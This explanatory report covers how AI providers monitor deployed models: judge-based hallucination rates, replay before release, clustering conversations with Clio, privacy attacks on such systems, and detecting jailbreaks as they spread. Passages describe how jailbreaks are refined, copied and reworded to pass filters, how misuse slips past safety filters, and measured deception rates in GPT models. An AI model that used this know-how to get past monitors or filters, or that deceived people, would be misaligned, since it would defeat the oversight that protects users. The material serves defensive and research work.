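A judge's error rates may differ between the two versions. Suppose the new version's true hallucination rate is still 4.0%, but its style leads the judge to flag 6.6% of its sound answers instead of 5%. The observed rate will be about 9.5%, and the corrected estimate will rise to 6.0% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger errors when judge models graded answers to test questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with the same error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

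This happened because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma 3's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The divisor in the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, and a small divisor magnifies any error in the numerator. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the divisor for each model with a confidence interval. A shared correction can still mislead when the divisors do not differ significantly. This happened in mathematics, where the correction produced a gap of 8.9 points between the models when the true gap was 0.3.

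PPI++ avoids using the same judge error rates for different models. It starts from the rate that people find in a small sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it by comparing the judge's verdicts on that sample with its verdicts on the full set. In the biology test it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. It also requires new human labels for every model. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it remains valid when false answers are more common in the labelled sample than in the test data. This holds only if the judge's mistakes depend solely on whether the answer is true, and in Fiedler's biology test they clearly also depended on the model. Two successive versions of one model are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a provider can confirm this only by labelling some answers from both versions.

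### Changes that imitate a worse model

Users may ask a better model harder questions. Suppose 2% of answers to easy questions and 10% of answers to hard questions are false, both before and after an update. If hard questions grow from a quarter of traffic to half, the overall hallucination rate rises from 4% to 6% even though the model is no worse at either kind.

The documents the model retrieves can also change, and so can the judge. If an update from the judge's provider makes it flag 6.6% of sound answers instead of 5%, the observed rate rises just as it did in the example of the new writing style.

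Randomly assigning users during a staged rollout partly solves this problem, but users who get the better model may gradually give it harder tasks, so the two groups' requests can become less comparable. The fairest comparison uses each user's first requests after assignment.

Replay gives both versions the same prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response, and a judge with fixed instructions grades it. After release, the same judge grades real traffic to test the forecast from the replay.

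Replay also needs fewer prompts, because differences in difficulty affect both versions equally. If the judge flags both versions' answers to 5% of the prompts, about 2,600 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 8.0% to 9.5%, instead of 5,600 for each version.

Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, looking for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst one was too low by a factor of 21. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as the state of the tools, and less from changes in what users asked. Replay also covers only the next response, so it misses how users react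 to a new model.

A provider can cancel some of these errors by replaying the same conversations through the old model as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way. For deception and similar behaviour, the replayed rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from its real rates by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would hide many real changes if the company compared a replay directly with live traffic.

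Removing personal details can create false alarms. In replays for GPT-5.5, fabricated facts seemed to become more common, but OpenAI suspected that its de-identification software caused some of the flags, perhaps more for one model than for the other. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when false answers are rare. If only 0.1% of answers were false, fewer than 2% of the flags from the judge in the earlier example would be correct.

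The judge has to stay the same throughout. OpenAI changed its replay system so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts. If a provider has to replace a judge, it can run both judges on the same stored answers and measure the difference. A judge that searches the web may grade differently as the web changes, so it should grade answers from both model versions during the same period.

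### Factual errors in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published several measurements based on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5, a judge with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the results.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
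| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3. Both new models did better on both error measures, so the choice of definition does not affect the conclusion. It does affect the comparison between the two older models, since o3 made slightly fewer false claims than GPT-4o but had more responses with a major error. The last column guards against another misreading. A model can avoid errors by saying less, and gpt-5-main did make 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o.

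Prompts from real traffic were harder than public test questions. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false on the ChatGPT prompts, compared with 0.7% to 1.0% on three public sets. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the two tests graded claims.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared three successive versions on representative prompts. The website Aigazine reports the figures.

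| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The update to GPT-5.1 apparently made hallucinations more common. Whether the rise in flawed responses exceeds chance depends on the sample size, which Aigazine gives only as thousands of prompts. The difference would be 1.7 standard deviations with 2,000 responses per model and 2.8 with 5,000. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

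The two sets of results also show why rates from different system cards are not comparable. Between August and December, the share of false claims for GPT-5 Thinking fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the prompts or the grading probably changed as well.

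For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also measured deception in live traffic from an A/B test before release. Judge models read the models' reasoning and found deception in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures include fabricated facts and citations and false reports about tools, so they are not hallucination rates.

In 2026 OpenAI began running its main hallucination test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, and warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

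A test made up of questions that an older model got wrong can favour the newer model. Suppose that two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but only half of those questions are the same. The new model will fail only half of the questions that the old model got wrong, although it is no more accurate overall. The bias is smaller if the questions are chosen from the errors of several earlier models. The test is good for checking whether known errors have gone away, but it can miss new ones.

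### Disagreement between repeated answers

Between full measurements, a provider can check for warning signs with less work by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the answers contradict one another. A model that is guessing a date will often give a different one each time, so the provider can detect the guessing without knowing the right date.

The method misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently, such as an error from its training data or from an outdated document. An update can also make answers more uniform without making them more accurate, so disagreement can fall while the hallucination rate stays the same. A sudden rise in disagreement is a reason to grade a larger sample, but a low level is weak evidence that the answers are true.

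## How can millions of conversations be searched for problems nobody has named yet?

A provider can find problems that nobody has defined by grouping similar conversations, having a language model describe each group, and letting analysts check the descriptions for anything unexpected. By contrast, every measurement described so far requires somebody to decide in advance what to count. For example, a hallucination rate needs a definition of a hallucination, and a safety filter needs examples of the harm it should catch.

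Clio, which Anthropic presented in December 2024, is the best-documented system of this kind. The models it used then are long out of date, but the company still runs it, and it is now called Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to a map of topics

Clio first extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each conversation. A simple program can count the turns, but Clio needs a small language model to identify facets such as what the user wants the assistant to do. The model reads the conversation and writes a short summary that should leave out names and other private details.

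An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of numbers. Because Clio embeds the summaries rather than the original text, two conversations with the same purpose can end up close together even if their wording is very different. The result also depends on what the analyst asks about each conversation. Summaries of topics will place requests for help with Python close together, while summaries of how users phrase their prompts will group requests that share an unusual template, whatever their topic.

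Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm from 1982. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats the last two steps until little changes. It tries to make the following sum small, where eᵢ is the embedding of summary i and c(i) is its nearest centre:

Σ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖².

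Analysts choose the number of clusters, k, to suit the size of the dataset, and it can be many thousands. There is no single correct value, because conversations don't fall into clearly separate groups.

A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad groups at the top. Anthropic gives this example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

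| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Conversation | A user wants a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing |
| Summary | The user wants a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
| Cluster | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
| Broader group | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
| Top-level group | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

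Some detail disappears at each stage. The summary replaces video marketing with "digital marketing", and the cluster title omits small businesses.

Analysts explore the resulting clusters as a tree or as a map that places similar clusters close together. They can colour the map by language, growth or safety-filter score. For example, an analyst might open the writing group, notice a large cluster of formulaic text written for search engines and ask the safety team to investigate.

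### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations, which a model had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

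This was easier than finding an unknown problem. Clio formed the small clusters itself but was given the correct list of broad topics to sort them into. Each topic had about a thousand conversations on average. When Clio also had to devise the broad topics, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for propaganda could easily skip a group with that title.

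People also checked samples of real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there. The inaccurate summaries mainly left out requests from long conversations that covered several topics.

Anthropic estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. Of this, $45 is for the small model to read every conversation, $3.75 for describing the clusters and 6 cents for building the hierarchy. At the same prices, analysing 10 million conversations a day would cost a provider about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes short conversations of 1,000 tokens.

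### Misleading labels

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use the system for the first time. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They wrote the questions and received only the clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly phrased question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that this is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still failed on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

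Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions tend to "assume the worst". The instructions for writing them favour labels that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. If a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will do so even when there is none. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations. The accuracy figures from 2024 do not cover this kind of question, because they come from topic summaries rather than judgements about behaviour.

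Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. If an analyst runs Clio separately on January's and February's conversations, a topic may seem to appear, split or vanish even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. Once an analyst finds a possible problem in a cluster, the provider can define it, train or prompt a classifier to recognise it, and track its rate with the methods for detecting drift.

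### Misuse found through clusters

In late September 2024, Clio revealed the spam network mentioned earlier through a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic investigated the accounts and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic usually does not ban an account for a single violation of its rule against such content, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also showed heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

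Several of these operations varied their text enough to evade a search for matching strings. Their summaries were still similar, so Clio grouped them. This gave investigators a reason to look at the accounts, but not enough evidence that the accounts worked together.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse but did not know what form they would take. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations where Claude did this, then used the results to adjust the safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US election that November, Claude selected conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked more closely at others. Most of the election-related activity they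 removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

Selecting a subject first makes small patterns easier to see. In the earlier example, an operator sends 200 requests a day from 40 accounts, hidden among 10 million. A random sample of one million conversations would contain about 20 of those requests. Even if all 20 landed in the same cluster of 100, the cluster's title would probably describe the other 80. If the analyst first narrowed the 10 million to 50,000 conversations on the right subject, the cluster could contain all 200 requests and little else. But the analyst has to know which subject to choose. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a harm is absent.

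### Comparison with safety filters

Clio can also show where existing filters make mistakes. Anthropic took a random sample of 500,000 conversations and had a model give each one a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most concerning). Anthropic then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety filters had flagged.

| Average concern score | Share flagged | Likely meaning | Example |
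|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The filters work | "Ethically unconstrained" role-play |
| High | Low | The filters miss harmful content | Some requests for explicit content |
| Low | High | The filters flag harmless content | Choosing a profile picture |
| Low | Low | The filters work | Legal discussions |

The correlation between the filter's results and the concern scores was 0.71, so a linear fit on one explains about half of the variation in the other. The remaining disagreements are useful because they are averages over whole clusters. Either measure may make a random mistake about a single conversation, but if they disagree about hundreds of similar ones, one of them probably has a systematic fault.

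The filters often flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain the same kind of personal information as attempts to track somebody. They also flagged programming questions about security and networks, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused requests that the filters didn't flag.

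Anthropic treated the concern score as the correct answer in this comparison. This has some support, since the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of 200 conversations. But if the scoring model and the filters both fail to recognise a new kind of harm, its cluster will have a low score and few flags, just like a harmless one. An analyst can then find the cluster only by reading its description.

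### Privacy in research runs and safety runs

For research, Anthropic relies on four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to omit private information. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes a cluster has the same instructions as the summariser. Finally, an auditor model rates each description and removes any that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

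In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the original texts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Anthropic had checked the auditor on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% of them correctly.

Clio's safety runs omit the minimum cluster size and the audit, and authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, confirms that the company uses "a different version of Clio" for safety work. The evidence for Clio's privacy therefore comes from a configuration the safety team does not use.

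Protecting privacy conflicts with finding misuse. The minimum cluster size that protects small groups also hides misuse by a few accounts, and an anonymous cluster is of little use to a team deciding which accounts to close.

Anthropic lets only a small number of staff see the results of safety runs, and they read conversations only after something has raised suspicion. Customers with agreements that forbid the company to retain their data are exempt. Searching without clusters would also reduce privacy, because staff would have to read more conversations to find the same misuse. But a user's protection in a safety run depends on the company following its own rules, and outsiders cannot check from published results whether it does. Research runs are also not fully separate from safety work, because Anthropic passes clusters that reveal misuse in them to its safety team, though only in aggregated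 form.

Anthropic also ruled out automatic penalties based only on clusters when it published Clio, so a person has to review the accounts first. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 do not belong there, banning every account in it could punish about 30 innocent users.

### Tests of the privacy protections

A simple test for privacy leaks is to plant recognisable strings in conversations and look for them in the published descriptions. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) put invented email addresses, phone numbers and phrases into 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the descriptions quoted typical conversations, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and using software to delete anything resembling an identifier reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The result shows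 mainly that descriptions should not quote users, which Clio's do not. The drop to zero is less convincing because the deletion software had patterns written for the planted strings.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested Clio's design against an attacker who adds their own conversations to the data. They ran a local copy of the system on real chats from WildChat mixed with synthetic medical chats, which were the targets. The attacker knew a person's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease from the cluster descriptions. With Claude models running the system, the attack succeeded for 39% of the targets. A language model that guessed from the same facts without the descriptions was right for 22%.

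The attacker could also choose to answer only when a description clearly revealed the disease. With five known symptoms and 1,000 conversations in the run, the attacker answered for 26% of the targets and was correct every time. The share fell to 8% with 10,000 conversations and to 2% with 100,000. The last figure is only two of the 100 test chats, but the attacker learned the disease in both.

Across four families of models, 163 descriptions revealed a target's disease, and the auditor passed every one, giving more than half of them its best score. Its reasoning was that age and sex are common facts and that the descriptions contained no names. This probably explains why it failed here but was 98% accurate in Anthropic's test, where the private examples contained details such as names and addresses. In another experiment, Annamalai and colleagues recovered secret software keys from 56% of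 the target chats, so the weakness extends beyond medical facts that some people might consider too general to be private.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it. Before publishing the clusters from its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The team could not identify anyone but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially.

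The company considers an attack with planted conversations possible but impractical. It argues that attackers would not know the researchers' question or the dates of the sample, that their conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic, and that staff check every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know the design of a study, and that malicious users already send AI services very large numbers of messages. The Imperial team's result suggests that someone who only reads the published clusters is unlikely to identify a user. Because the team planted no conversations, the result does not settle whether an attack that did so would be practical.

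### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy replaces trust in a model's discretion with a mathematical limit. It adds random noise to the analysis so that the results would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set S of possible results, the analysis M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

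A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ, a very small allowance for failure.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a version of Clio with this guarantee at Google. Their system adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, then drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords. The second model never sees a conversation, so an instruction planted in one cannot make it repeat somebody's words.

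The noise hides small counts. If the keyword counts have a privacy budget of ε = 1 and each conversation contributes five keywords, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. That is enough to obscure a keyword that appears in three conversations, but not one that appears in 200.

Liu and colleagues compared the topics in Urania's descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The total ε below is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

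| Total ε | Largest factor for one conversation (e^ε) | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | 150 | 8% |

Between the second row and the last, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the descriptions became vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the question under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language models that compared the two kinds of description preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but both kinds averaged below 1.4 on a separate scale of 1 to 5.

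The evidence that the noise protects users in practice is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested whether a simple detector could tell if one sensitive conversation was in the data. It scored 0.58 against the copy of Clio and 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. With only 200 runs, chance could easily account for that difference. Annamalai and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they attacked Urania with Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% for Clio.

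Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately. If someone has ten conversations in the data, the effective ε can be ten times as large, so a strict setting of 1 can become 10, raising the limit from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. A provider can sample only one conversation per user, but it then loses the histories that reveal slow accumulation.

Google has nevertheless used Urania on real prompts for making and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) gives as the reason for this choice that the method does not rely on a model to remove private data perfectly.

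Newer methods lose less accuracy, but they require analysts to know more in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions analysts want to answer. A model identifies the attributes the questions need, such as a user's task and topic, and sorts each conversation into categories. The system then releases an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one, which analysts can query as often as they like without further loss of privacy. On factual questions about WildChat at ε = 1, answers from SHIP's table were correct 63% of the time, compared with 6% for answers from Urania's descriptions.

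The comparison favours SHIP, which was built to answer such questions, while Urania is meant for open exploration. The paper does not test whether SHIP can reveal patterns that nobody anticipated. SHIP also lost long sequences of topics within a conversation, because few conversations share exactly the same sequence. Differential privacy deliberately hides any pattern that depends on a few conversations, so it is better suited to studying common uses of AI than to finding a new form of misuse while it is still rare.

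### Transcripts of AI agents

Agents create a different problem of scale because a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, the research organisation that released the analysis tool Docent in March 2025. At the prices in Clio's cost estimate, reading 100,000 transcripts of 200,000 tokens each would cost $5,000, about 150 times as much as reading the same number of short chats. A brief summary of such a transcript would also omit most of the agent's steps, possibly including the one where something went wrong.

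Docent therefore usually starts with a more specific question than Clio does. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model checks each transcript for attempts to open files that do not exist and describes what the agent was trying to do. A second step groups these descriptions by cause. The developer has to suspect a problem with file access but does not need to know why it happens.

Transluce used to offer searching and clustering as the main way to use Docent. Transluce's *Search and clustering* now recommends that users have a coding agent write a multi-step plan, which can include clustering. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a user asks why GPT-5.1 Codex does worse than GPT-5 Codex. The agent finds the tasks on which the newer model did worse, compares its failed runs with the older model's successful ones, and checks whether the differences explain the lower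 score. This last check matters because a failed run may contain odd actions that had no effect on the result.

Docent can also turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a judge model applies to every transcript, so developers can measure how common the behaviour is. They can open any transcript to check whether the judge was right. Outside researchers who use Clio cannot open the conversations, because its privacy rules hide them.

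## How is a new jailbreak noticed as it spreads?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a reusable (or "universal") one works with almost any harmful question a user adds to it. Users copy and adapt reusable jailbreaks, which leaves patterns across many accounts, such as the shared prompt structure that Clio found in sexually explicit role-play.

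### From first trials to variants

The table lists the signals of a reusable jailbreak, starting with its first trials. Every signal can also have a harmless cause, so analysts have to investigate further before they act.

| Stage | What happens | Signal | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | A few users revise a prompt until it works | A burst of refusals on one account, then an answer on the same subject | The model wrongly refused a reasonable request |
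| Publication | Somebody posts the prompt online | A post on a forum or website, often before anything shows in the logs | The claim is false |
| Copying | Many users paste the prompt | Near-duplicate prompts from unrelated accounts; fewer refusals on one topic | A popular template, or an update that made the model less cautious |
| Variants | Users reword the prompt, often after a block | Families of similar prompts, some of which pass the filter | Users adapt a template to their own needs |

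A few people do most of the jailbreak development. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% posted only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days. People shared jailbreaks mainly on Reddit and Discord until September 2023, then mainly on websites that collect prompts.

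A published claim of a jailbreak may be wrong or exaggerated. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed in a post to have obtained useful information on explosives and other sensitive subjects from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

People can copy a successful attack within a day of seeing it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 563,349 logged attacks from an online game. Players guarded virtual bank accounts with instructions to a language model, attacked other players' accounts, and could read every attack on their own. Within a week, they reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.7% of those that had failed. When players reused a successful attack within two weeks, they did so within a day 81% of the time. The game rewarded attacks, so these shares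 may not apply to chatbot users, but the speed suggests that a weekly search of the logs could come too late.

To find variants, Chen and colleagues split each text into overlapping sequences of five characters. They divided the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in either, and put texts into the same family if the result was at least 0.6. If somebody replaces one five-letter word in ten, the result is still about 0.74. The method grouped 271,378 different texts into 121,226 families. In a check of 130 pairs from the same family, both texts used the same technique in 98% of pairs. Heavier rewording can split a family, so a provider may also need to compare meanings.

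Small changes can get a jailbreak past a safeguard. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested rarely worked. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. By the calculation above, many such variants would still belong to the original's family, so a search for near-duplicates could find them.

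A falling refusal rate is easiest to see within one topic. Suppose a model normally refuses 95% of 2,000 daily requests about a forbidden subject. If users send 100 more requests with a jailbreak that always works, the refusal rate falls to 90.5%, about nine standard deviations below normal. Among 10 million requests on all subjects, the same 100 would be too few to notice. This method works only if the software can identify the subject, which some jailbreaks disguise.

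### JailbreaksOverTime

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. One group of about 900 jailbreaks comes mainly from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and Huang's team relabelled because many of its entries were not reusable jailbreaks.

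The other 3,000 are simulated from 76 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users could vote on jailbreaks. Archived copies of the site show how the votes changed over time. For each day, the researchers drew ten of these jailbreaks at random. About half the draws favoured those with the most votes, to imitate novices who choose something well known, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest attacks. The researchers then added a different harmful question to each jailbreak that lacked one. Most of the dataset therefore repeats a small number of texts, about 40 times each on average, which probably makes detection easier than in live traffic.

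A small language model trained to detect jailbreaks, using human labels for the first month, missed more of them over the next nine months when it was left unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. On average it missed about 4% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The researchers then tried self-labelling. Each week they had the detector label the new prompts, added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trained a new detector for the following week. This cut the miss rate to 0.3% at the same false-alarm rate, with no human labels after the first month. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

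Self-labelling can work when jailbreaks change gradually. If a new variant keeps half the text of an old one, the detector may recognise the familiar half and label the whole prompt as a jailbreak. After retraining on that label, it can also recognise the new half and catch a later variant that shares only that half.

### The risk of learning from mistakes

If the detector misses a jailbreak, self-labelling adds it to the training data as a harmless prompt, and the next detector may learn to let it through. Piet and colleagues found several settings in which self-labelling helped little or did harm. The table gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

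| Setting | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month of initial labels, smaller model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month of initial labels, only the final layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

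The wrong labels caused the trouble, because the same detectors did well with correct ones (last column). Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about, to save money, also failed, with a miss rate of 2.2%. The researchers ran these variations only once, so small differences may be chance. For example, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, self-labelling after one week of initial labels was better than no retraining (2.7% against 4.5%).

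Live traffic is a harder test because jailbreaks are probably much rarer there. The dataset contains about 90 jailbreaks and 450 harmless prompts a week, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% mislabels one harmless prompt as a jailbreak about every two weeks. If 10,000 of a provider's 10 million daily requests were jailbreaks, the same rate would mislabel about 10,000 harmless requests a day, and about half of the supposed jailbreaks in the next training set would be harmless.

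Self-labelling is therefore reasonable when a detector starts with plenty of human labels, attacks change slowly and jailbreaks are common in the data. Otherwise, people need to check a sample of the new labels, including some prompts that the detector passed. A provider can also test each new detector on a fixed set of human-labelled prompts before replacing the old one.

### Tests of what a prompt unlocks

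Self-labelling cannot be relied on to find a completely new kind of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which looks at the effect of a prompt instead of its wording:

1. A moderation program checks the model's answers, and only prompts that produced a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the question that came with it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
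3. The system attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten known harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a reusable jailbreak.

The test model normally refuses all ten questions, so harmful answers suggest that the added text caused them. The system counts kinds of harm because a model sometimes answers the original question again instead of the new one. Ten harmful answers of the same kind would then not show whether the text is reusable.

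Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The self-labelling detector did better on these familiar attacks but worse on two automated attack methods that were absent from the dataset. It caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%. With self-labelling alone, most of these attacks would have entered the next training set labelled as harmless.

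The detector can block a prompt before the model answers. Active monitoring works only after the model has given a harmful answer, and it makes ten more calls to a model, so it is better suited to finding examples for analysts. It may miss the first use of a jailbreak, for example because the question was mild, but it has more chances to catch one that spreads.

Apart from the tests on automated attacks, the results cover only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message. They also depend on the assumption that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. The data are from 2023, so the 0.3% miss rate is not a reliable estimate for current attacks.

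### Batches and streams of prompts

Research in 2026 found that filtering prompts one at a time is not enough to stop repeated automated attempts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) also reports weaknesses in defences that group similar queries. One response is to test many prompts together.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) proposes checking whether a batch of prompts differs from clean traffic by applying a calibrated two-sample test to the model's hidden states for each prompt. The test needs a reference set without attacks but no examples of jailbreaks.

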